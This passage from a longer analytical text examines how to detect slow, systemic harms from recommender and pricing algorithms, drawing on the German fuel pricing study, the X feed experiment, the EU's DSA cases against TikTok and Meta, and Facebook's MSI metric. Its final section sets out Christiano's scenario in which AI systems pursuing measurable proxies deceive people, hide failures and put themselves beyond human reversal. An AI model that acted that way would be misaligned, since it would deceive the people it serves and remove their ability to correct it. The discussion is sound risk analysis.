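In an A/B test that gives the change to a random half of viewers, those with the change lose an average of 0.35 points and those without it lose 0.25, a difference of 0.1. When everyone has the change, each viewer loses 0.6 points, so the test misses five sixths of the harm. Adding users or running the test longer would not help. A small holdout group has the same weakness, because nearly all of its members' friends have the change.

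To measure the rest, researchers have to compare whole groups of people who affect one another, such as towns or markets. Outsiders can sometimes do this with public records alone.

### Systemic and delayed harms

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines a systemic harm as one that is "pervasively embedded in society" and a delayed harm as one that appears some time after its cause. A harm can be delayed without being systemic, as when one person regrets a chatbot's advice a year later.

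Chan and colleagues argue that even software making low-stakes decisions can cause both kinds of harm, because small effects add up and can be hard to repair. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. If such a program set rents 1 percent too high, a tenant paying $1,500 a month would lose about $15 a month and might never suspect the software. Across a million such apartments, tenants would lose about $180 million a year.

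They expect more harms of this kind from systems that work out for themselves how to reach a goal and act without a person approving each step. But they note that many systemic and delayed harms come from algorithms that weren't trained to plan ahead. They find mixed evidence on whether social media contributes to mental illness and political polarization, and advise caution because the platforms are so large. A platform's size is a good reason to look harder for a harm, but it doesn't make the harm more likely to exist.

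### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software can create a loop between competitors. Suppose two petrol stations are across the road from each other. Each sells 500 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre and earns €40 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent, it sells 800 litres and earns €56 an hour until its rival responds. If the rival's manager takes a ten-hour day to respond, the first station earns €560 that day instead of €400.

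If the rival's software matches the cut within 15 minutes, the first station earns €14 in those 15 minutes and €35 an hour afterwards. That comes to about €355 for the day, which is less than it would have earned without the cut. A program that learns from its own results could therefore stop trying price cuts, even without any agreement between the stations.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for such an effect in Germany, where fuel station prices are public and pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for structural breaks (points where a data series changes abruptly) in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changes its price. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available.

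Comparing the margins of adopters and other stations could still mislead. A station might buy the software just as a nearby competitor closes, and the closure would raise its margin anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at a single station. Suppose 60 percent of stations adopt when their headquarters does and 20 percent adopt otherwise. If margins are 0.4 cents higher on average when headquarters adopts, the estimated effect of a station adopting is 0.4/(0.6 − 0.2), or 1 cent. This method fails if headquarters also made another change at the same time and that change raised margins.

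In the working-paper version of Assad's study, adoption raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same when one station adopted and rose by 28 percent when both did. On a margin of 8 cents per litre, a 28 percent rise adds about €1.12 to the price of a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice.

This pattern is better evidence than the size of the increase. If the software had only improved demand forecasts or cut staff costs, stations without competitors should also have gained, and so should stations that adopted it when their competitors hadn't. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, concluded that adoption "may have softened competition". The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any brand or software firm had behaved anticompetitively. Prices alone can't show whether the programs learned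 to avoid price cuts or people set them up that way.

Timing could help separate those explanations. An examiner can line up the two-station markets by the month the second station adopted the software. If margins jump in the first week, somebody probably chose higher prices. A climb over many months would fit programs that learn by trial and error, though managers could also have adjusted the settings gradually.

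A trial run by the software's seller could easily have missed the effect. If the seller gave the program to a random tenth of stations, only a tenth of the adopters in two-station markets would have a rival that also used it. Based on the working paper's estimate, the average gain for these adopters would be about 2.8 percent, a tenth of the gain if every station adopted the program.

### Coding tools in open-source projects

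Public records can also show when software teams adopt a new tool. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studies Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can edit several files, run commands and tests, and fix errors while a person supervises. Teams often store a Cursor configuration file with their code, and a project's version history shows when the file first appeared. The researchers searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and studied 806 projects that had such a file in April 2025 and at least ten stars, which users give to projects that interest them.

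The researchers compared these projects with a control group, before and after adoption. Suppose the adopting projects go from 10,000 new lines of code a month to 16,000, while the control projects go from 10,000 to 11,000. Assuming the adopting projects would also have risen by 1,000 lines without adoption, the estimated effect is 5,000 lines a month. The researchers can repeat the calculation for later months and for other outcomes, such as code complexity.

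The study found that Cursor increased development speed in the short term and code complexity in the long term. Complex code takes longer to understand and change, so a team that speeds up at first may work more slowly later. A seller who counted accepted suggestions during the first few weeks would see only the early gain.

A program that does more is usually more complex, so added complexity isn't always harmful. The examiner should also check whether later changes take longer or cause more bugs than changes of a similar size used to. If they don't, the added complexity may just reflect added features.

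The comparison is fair only if both groups would have developed alike without Cursor, and the researchers warn that this is unlikely if the groups differ systematically. A team may adopt a new tool because it is about to start a large project. Its output would rise in the first month and its code would grow more complex later, whatever tool it used. Checking that the groups followed similar trends before adoption helps, but it can't detect a burst of work that begins in the same month the team adopts the tool.

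The control group may also contain teams that used Cursor without storing a file for it, or used a rival product, which would shrink the measured effect. The projects are open source, so the results may not hold for a company that reviews every change. Coding agents have become much more capable since April 2025. Newer agents might write simpler code or repair old code, or they might produce complicated code faster.

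### Political feeds

Researchers have reached two apparently conflicting results about political feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The results, published in 2023, covered three months. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

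Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through a survey company, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

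About three quarters of participants had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
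|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance could easily explain every difference in the right-hand column, but not those in the middle one. Neither switch significantly changed which party people supported, how much they disliked the other party, or their well-being.

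Switching the algorithm off therefore did not return people's views to where they might have been without it. Imprecise measurement alone does not explain this. The published p-value for Republican priorities implies that switching it off had an effect of between −1.2 and +3.1 points, so a full reversal of the 4.7-point shift is unlikely.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media, and some users then followed conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feed. On an examiner's map, the list of followed accounts is a return path that remains after the algorithm is removed.

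New follows probably account for only part of the lasting effect. The algorithm led fewer than 4 in 100 people to start following conservative accounts, while more than 7 in 100 changed their view of Ukraine's president. Opinions may also simply last once people form them.

The evidence that the effect lasts is also weaker than the evidence that it occurs, because the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for any participant. The researchers compared people who had been using the chronological feed with people who had been using X's default feed, and the first group may be easier to influence for other reasons. A stronger test would give chronological users the algorithm for seven weeks, return a random half to the old feed, and survey everyone months later.

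### Two readings of the feed experiments

One reasonable reading is that feed algorithms have little political influence. Besides the Meta result, Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with. The X experiment did not change party support or hostility either. The direction of the shift may also depend on what was popular on one platform in one summer. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said that the algorithm promotes engaging posts, which in this case happened to be conservative (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, Science Media Centre Spain, 2026).

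The other reading is that experiments that only switch an algorithm off start too late. By 2020 most Facebook users had spent years with its algorithm, and their friends, groups and opinions may already have adjusted to it. The X experiment supports this reading because switching the algorithm off also produced no change there, even though switching it on had an effect. The Meta result is therefore not strong evidence that algorithms have no influence, but this doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had any.

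Three months may also be too short. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, notes that opinions on current issues may shift faster than party loyalty, which could take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, told Science Media Centre Spain that seven weeks can't reveal the effects of years of exposure.

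Both experiments assigned feeds to individuals, so even a longer version could miss effects that reach both groups. Suppose politicians learn that angry posts spread further and begin to write more of them. A participant with a chronological feed also sees those posts, hears about them from friends, and reads about them in the newspaper. If her views change as much as those of participants with the algorithmic feed, the experiment would find no difference. Science Media Centre Spain also quotes Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, who points out that journalists and politicians carry what happens on X into other media.

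This objection applies equally to the X and Meta experiments, and it is a good reason not to treat either result as a feed's total effect on politics. But it doesn't show that the total effect is large or harmful, because a change in the whole environment could also weaken an algorithm's influence. For example, newspapers might correct false claims that spread on X, and everyone would read the corrections.

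Gauthier and colleagues cite other research that found important negative effects of internet access and social media. Studies of access can include changes that affect a whole community, but they can't separate the algorithm's effects from those of everything else that comes with internet access. For now, the most defensible conclusion is that a feed can shift some opinions within weeks, but the combined effect of all feeds over many years is unknown.

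### What European law makes platforms examine

Outsiders often need help from the law to study what a feed shows each person, because that isn't public in the way petrol prices and open-source code are. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for some wider effects themselves. They must assess systemic risks, including those that their recommender systems create or worsen (Article 34), and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Article 35).

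TikTok completed this exercise in its 2025 assessment without measuring the effect in question. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok accepted that repeatedly seeing similar videos may harm people even if each video follows its rules. Its main remedy is software that avoids showing too many such videos in a row. TikTok rated the remaining risk "Medium", partly based on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules, but those figures don't measure repetition among the videos it permits. TikTok also reported how many people used the controls it offers, but not whether those controls worked.

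A better measure would count how often users get long runs of similar videos, and report the result separately for the users who get the most. Suppose sad videos make up 60 percent of the feed for one in every hundred users and 2 percent for everyone else, or about 2.6 percent on average. If the company halves the share for everyone else, the average falls by 38 percent without helping the users most at risk.

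An outside auditor can use test accounts to measure how strongly the feed responds to one kind of behavior. Some accounts watch every sad video to the end, others skip them, and the auditor compares what the app shows each set over the next few hundred videos. This test can't show how many real people behave that way or whether the videos harm them.

### The addictive-design cases in late 2026

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had announced several findings on TikTok and Meta by November 2026, all of them preliminary.

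| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TikTok | Researchers' access to public data |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar, potentially harmful videos |

In February, the European Commission said TikTok needed to change its basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks, including at night. It based its view on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts. Such evidence can show what a company knew and failed to examine. The Commission would still need a comparison like those holdout groups provide to learn how much harm the design causes.

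The European Commission's announcement of the November finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes a reinforcing loop in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, the Commission found that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time priority over users' stated wish to see less of something. It suggested that TikTok test its algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

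TikTok may inspect the case file and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

These cases proceed more slowly than the products change. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and reached its preliminary finding on addictive design in July 2026, according to Eunews (2026). A team that completes one product test every two weeks would finish more than 50 tests in that time. An examiner who uses such a finding should check which version of the product it describes.

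The Commission also presented the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, a proposal that would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. This proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate one on minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Some members of the European Parliament want the features off by default instead. One of them, Kathleen Van Brempt, objects in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that a switch hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user.

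An off switch could also help researchers measure harm. A platform could remind a random half of its users that the switch exists, then compare them with the other half. Comparing people who use the switch with those who don't would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. If 20 percent of the reminded users and 5 percent of the others turn scrolling off, and the reminded group sleeps 3 minutes longer on average, the estimated gain for someone who responds to the reminder is 3/0.15, or 20 minutes a night. This is the same calculation as in the petrol study, with the reminder in place of the headquarters' decision.

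### Data access and mandatory holdouts

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. It also requires these platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok cover access to public data, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24 in *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, so researchers can't assume that a legal right will get them data promptly.

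Researchers should ask platforms for the results of past experiments, because the Pandora study showed that ordinary usage records are not enough to establish a delayed effect. The results should include which users were in each group and which outcomes the company measured, so that researchers can look for effects the company had no reason to check. The dates when a feature reached each country would also be useful, because researchers could use them to compare whole populations, as in the study of petrol stations.

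A right of access can't reveal the results of a long experiment if the company never ran one. In 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed requiring platforms to run long-term holdouts. Facebook withheld ads from a random group of users for nine years, which shows that a large company can do this. A legal duty would also prevent companies from avoiding bad results by not running the experiments.

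The value of such a rule would depend on what the platform had to track, since minutes watched don't measure sleep or satisfaction. Someone outside the company would also need to check the results, because the company would have a strong interest in how they turned out.

Even a well-designed holdout compares individuals within one product, so it would find only 0.1 of the 0.6 points of harm in the example of friends who stop meeting. To find the rest, a platform could introduce a change in some regions and not in others. This method can detect only much larger effects, because the number of regions matters more than the number of people in them. If regions differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 percent, then by the earlier rule of thumb, a test with 20 regions in each group can reliably detect only changes of about 2.7 percent or more. Detecting a 1 percent change would take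 144 regions in each group. Friendships across regional borders would also make the comparison less accurate.

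## Changing the objective and checking that the change holds

A company whose system does slow harm can add a counterweight to the objective, replace the metric, lengthen the horizon, make the system explore, require people to approve launches on qualitative grounds, or withdraw the feature. These responses run roughly from easiest to hardest, with exceptions. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while Facebook spent years correcting a replacement metric.

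Companies set objectives at several levels, so an objective at one level can also undo a fix at another. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes four levels: the formula that ranks items, the measures that decide a launch after one or two weeks, the measures that judge a team against a holdout group over 6 to 12 months, and the company's overall goals. If the video app's engineers add viewer satisfaction to the ranking formula but launches still depend on two weeks of minutes watched, later launches can gradually undo the fix.

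### Adding a counterweight

Suppose the app ranks videos by

score = predicted minutes + w × predicted satisfaction

where viewers rate satisfaction from 1 to 5. A joke with a delayed ending holds viewers for 3 minutes and earns a 2. A woodworking video holds them for 2 minutes and earns a 4. The woodworking video ranks higher once w passes 0.5. This is a cheap change, because engineers keep the existing system and adjust one number. But if the joke's maker stretches it until it holds viewers for 10 minutes, w has to pass 4.

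Facebook ran into a similar problem when it tried to demote harmful posts. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article about internal documents, reports that Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software judged to be bad. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving such a score still left the post at the top of a feed. An examiner should therefore test a counterweight on the highest-scoring items as well as on typical ones.

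The predicted survey answers used as a counterweight may also be a poor measure. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, videos predicted to score two standard deviations above average would get actual answers only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Participants also said that people seldom choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so the wording of the question matters a lot.

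Even so, a weak signal can help. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes, partly from clicks on the X that hides a post. Cunningham and colleagues report that using the model in ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3 percent and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 percent. Those figures cover what people saw and how they rated it, but don't show whether the improvement lasted.

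### YouTube's changes of metric

Replacing the metric goes further, because the system no longer optimizes the old measure alongside the new one. YouTube explained its switch from views to watch time in a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The new system favored videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on videos watched afterwards. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found.

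YouTube later reported in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the change immediately reduced views by 20 percent. In its 2012 post, it reported that total viewing time rose at once and kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues also credit the switch with a long-term increase in retention (how many people keep using the product), but the 2021 post they cite gives no retention figure. Neither of YouTube's posts compares the change with a holdout group, so other improvements may explain some of the later growth.

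A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2021 the company no longer equated viewing with happiness. Its engineer Cristos Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now counts "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars. Since few people answer the surveys, a model predicts everyone else's answers, and YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

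Testing the model on held-back answers is good practice, but it covers only people who respond. The four-star threshold may also be too low, because people rarely give fewer than four stars. A rating given soon after a video can't reflect how tired the viewer feels the next morning. YouTube also recognizes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it demotes such videos whatever their ratings.

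### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, to improve users' well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a second reason found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

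The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers then adjusted these points according to how the people knew each other. Before that adjustment, ten people arguing at length under a post earned it 300 points, the same as 300 likes.

Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that comments were declining more slowly and that figures for daily users were mostly better. Posts from close contacts were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had become worse. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the most divisive posts did best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party's social media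 team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Publishers and parties had their own reasons to blame Facebook, but the company's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

Facebook's holdout results look milder. According to Cunningham and colleagues, MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people who had the changes and a group that had gone six months without them. But both groups saw posts from parties that had turned negative, so the comparison would miss much of the harm that Facebook's staff described.

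Facebook then reduced the weights in stages. It cut the weight of an emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and according to one document, the change had no effect on their activity. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all, although they don't say how long the company tracked activity.

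Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singles out anger, when the extra weight applied to all five new reactions. The objection is fair, because people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so the formula gave far more points to love. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2.1 billion points a week, compared with 63 billion from likes. But angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation or toxic content. An examiner who looked only at each signal's share of all points could have dismissed anger as too rare to matter.

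### Lengthening the horizon

A company can keep its metric but count later results instead of immediate ones. This usually means accepting slightly less use now for better retention later. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos followed this pattern, and Facebook saw the reverse when it removed its rules against clickbait for some users. Workshop participants generally believed that many measures of content quality raise retention. Several platforms privately reported that predicted survey answers also correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

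The same workshop found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement also raises retention. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, their time on the site was 3 percent lower after 10 days and still falling when the test ended. This suggests that increasing short-term engagement doesn't always reduce later use. In practice, teams usually have to choose how much weight to give each signal.

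*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest, where people browse and save images, tried to find early behavior that predicts whether they will return. The researchers started with people who were active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers looked for what distinguished their behavior on the day between those two periods. Saving images and following a chain of related ones predicted a return. Once the researchers accounted for how much each person saw, browsing lightly across many subjects predicted a lower chance of returning.

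These are correlations, and the predictions were only modestly accurate, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70 (chance is 0.5). Randomized tests lasting three to four weeks provide better evidence. Rewarding images that led to deeper sessions raised the number of successful sessions (those with at least one action, such as a save or a search) by 0.36 percent and the number of weekly users by about 0.1 percent.

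A second reward at Pinterest penalized images that people opened and left within one second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less engaged and returning less often. Their behavior suggested a threshold of half a second. Pinterest then tested separate thresholds for regular and less regular users for a month, and both groups showed gains. Without the longer measurement and separate results for each group, Pinterest would have kept the first version.

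Retention is also a proxy, though a slower one than clicks. It corrects one important fault of clicks, because it falls when a product drives people away. But people can also return out of a habit they regret. Pinterest found that people came back about 2.2 hours sooner at the median after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, and a compulsive user might do the same. Nearly all the gains Pinterest reports are in use or return, apart from fewer complaints, such as hiding or reporting images. A longer horizon can also reward slow manipulation, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob.

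### Forced exploration and the sleep reminders

Exploration is the most direct remedy for narrowing because it supplies the missing data, but it means showing viewers some poor choices. It can also backfire. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a little random noise sped up degeneration.

Pinterest uses a milder form. It doubled the training weight of images that people engaged with but that were unlike their established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18 percent, and saves from the home feed rose by 0.42 percent.

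*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment in which a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users unintentionally carried out forced exploration. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of its users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

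The campaign reached 18.5 percent of the boosted group and 2.3 percent of the comparison group. During the campaign week, the boosted group as a whole used the app 14.75 percent more at night and 2.18 percent more in total. If the boost worked only by showing people a reminder, people who saw a reminder because of the boost used the app about 93 percent more at night. The researchers' separate week-by-week estimates show that the effects outlasted the campaign.

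| Week | Night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 | +3.6% | No clear effect |

Chance could not plausibly explain the increases in night use. The later estimates for total use are much less certain, and several only narrowly differ from zero.

The researchers think the recommender had underestimated some viewers' interest in celebrities. It showed them few such videos, so it collected little data that could correct the error, much as the video app lost track of a viewer's interest in woodworking. When some people watched the reminder, the model learned from their response, and their later feeds suited them better.

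The content of those feeds supports this account. For eight weeks after the campaign, the boosted group received more videos in categories popular with celebrity fans, such as games and anime, and fewer about books and cars. Categories that were closer to celebrity entertainment in earlier viewing tended to gain more share. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted feed didn't control, stayed the same. If the celebrities had made people like the app more, live-stream viewing would probably have risen too.

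The researchers also considered whether the reminders had acted as advertisements for celebrity content. If so, viewers should have become especially willing to watch celebrity-related videos when the app offered them. Instead, they became more willing to watch nearly everything it offered, with no clear link to celebrities. This is consistent with better choices of videos within each category.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The mix of recommended videos changed little, with games, for instance, going from about 3.9 to 4.1 percent. Most of the extra viewing would have to come from better choices within categories, which the researchers inferred from behavior and did not observe in the model. They report the largest shift towards celebrity content among people who had previously received a moderate amount, where the model had most to learn, but none of the differences from the group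 that had received the most was statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge they can't fully rule out a stronger general attachment to the platform as an explanation.

A direct test would exclude responses to the reminders from the training data for a random half of the people who receive the boost. If night use rises as much in that half as in the other, learning from those responses is not the cause.

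The researchers also describe the result as better matching between people and videos, which would be a benefit if viewers valued what they found. They measured neither sleep nor satisfaction and draw no conclusion about the effect on welfare. Night use rose, so the campaign clearly failed by its own aim, but the increase doesn't show how much sleep anyone lost. Among people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before, night use fell by about 2 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

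A company that puts a reminder into a feed should therefore expect people's responses to it to become training data. It could show the reminder outside the feed or exclude those responses from training. In either case, it should keep measuring night use after the campaign ends, because counting only how many people watched the reminders would have made the campaign look successful.

### Requiring approval and withdrawing a feature

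Human approval can catch a fault that no metric tracks, as OpenAI's expert testers nearly did with GPT-4o, but reviewers need the power to overrule the metrics. Human approval also takes more work than changing the formula because people have to examine each launch, and a company that runs 100 experiments a week can't examine them all closely.

In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares they were likely to gather as people passed them on. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg answered, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," so the change would be judged by its effect on meaningful social interactions (MSI), the metric it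 was meant to correct.

Qualitative judgment can also block a good change. At the last minute, Facebook dropped a 2019 proposal to give reactions different weights. A staff member later attributed the decision to caution about distinguishing between emotions. Reviewers should have to record their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds.

Withdrawing a feature removes the cause most completely, and Google's cut in mobile ads suggests that even a partial withdrawal can be worthwhile. But an examiner has to check what takes the feature's place. When Meta gave people chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The ordinary feeds had used quality measures as well as predicted engagement, and the chronological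 feeds lost some of that protection. Withdrawal may also leave earlier effects in place, as with the accounts people followed on X.

Letting users turn a feature off keeps it available for those who want it, but the default largely determines how many people go without it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document in which only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. In a separate Instagram study, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent without changing general well-being.

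### A procedure for verifying the change

Before launching a fix, the company should write down how much use it expects to lose at first. Otherwise it may mistake a planned loss for a failure. In 2018, Zuckerberg said he expected use to fall, but his announcement didn't say by how much or what result would reverse the change. Users later complained about their feeds in surveys, and about two years passed before Facebook removed the points for anger.

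Suppose the video app starts ranking by the minutes viewers say they are glad they spent. The company expects total minutes to fall by 1 to 3 percent in the first month. It keeps 500,000 viewers on the old ranking, which by the earlier calculation is enough to detect a change of about 0.4 percent in minutes. It also plans to ask viewers whether they are glad of the time they spent last month. If about half say yes, then by the earlier rule of thumb the company needs 40,000 answers from each group to detect a difference of one percentage point, which is a response rate of 8 percent in the holdout.

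The review date has to allow for the delay. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had reduced watch time by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but had raised it by 0.5 percent after about eleven weeks. If the effect changed at a steady rate between those points, it turned positive around week seven. The app's company therefore agrees on an early check for unexpected damage and a full review after six months.

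| Date | Result compared with the holdout group | Decision agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | Minutes down by no more than 3% | Continue |
| Week 4 | Minutes down by more than 3% | Look for a bug before continuing |
| Month 6 | At least 1 point more viewers are glad of their time, and no fewer are active | Keep the change |
| Month 6 | More viewers are glad of their time, but fewer are active | A named person outside the product team decides |
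| Month 6 | No detectable gain in either measure | Reverse the change |

Under the last row, the company drops the fix unless the evidence supports it. If the original harm is serious, the company could reasonably keep the fix unless there is clear evidence against it. Before anyone sees the results, it should choose between these rules and name the groups it will examine separately, such as infrequent viewers, because Pinterest's first penalty looked good on average.

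Separately from the holdout, the company should track how video makers respond, for example by counting how many new videos ask viewers to say they are glad they watched. It should also check the change with a question that the ranking doesn't use, to avoid the weakness of OpenAI's GPT-4o test. The survey in this example therefore asks about the whole of last month, and the company should keep the answers out of the training data.

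## Judging whether such loops could lead to catastrophe

Every remedy described so far depends on somebody being able to change the objective or switch the system off. Some researchers think people could lose that ability across whole economies, as capable AI systems take over more decisions and pursue goals that are easy to measure. They call this an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a severe and permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can run an A/B test for such an outcome, but an examiner can split the argument into steps and ask how well the evidence supports each one:

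1. Measurable goals are easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure.
2. Capable AI widens that gap.
3. Companies and governments pass more decisions to such systems.
4. The measured proxies come apart from what people want.
5. By then, nobody can reverse the arrangement.

Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, made-up probabilities of 95, 70, 80, 70 and 10 percent multiply to about 4 percent. Raising only the last one to 50 percent gives about 19 percent. More evidence for the first step would hardly change the total, because that step is already close to certain.

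### Christiano's version

The best-known version comes from *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He contrasts getting Bob to vote for Alice, where someone can try many messages and keep the ones that work, with helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. The second task takes more than trial and error, because somebody has to understand why a choice would turn out well.

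Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to strengthen the existing bias towards tasks whose results are easy to measure over short periods. He expects institutions to use it to pursue proxies that work well for a time and then fail.

| Institution | What it pursues | What this eventually rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit | Manipulating consumers and capturing regulators |
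| Investors' advisers | Investors' belief that their money has an effect | Deceiving investors about that effect |
| Law enforcement | Fewer complaints and a greater sense of security | Hiding failures and suppressing complaints |
| Legislatures | The appearance of solving problems | Making real problems harder to see |

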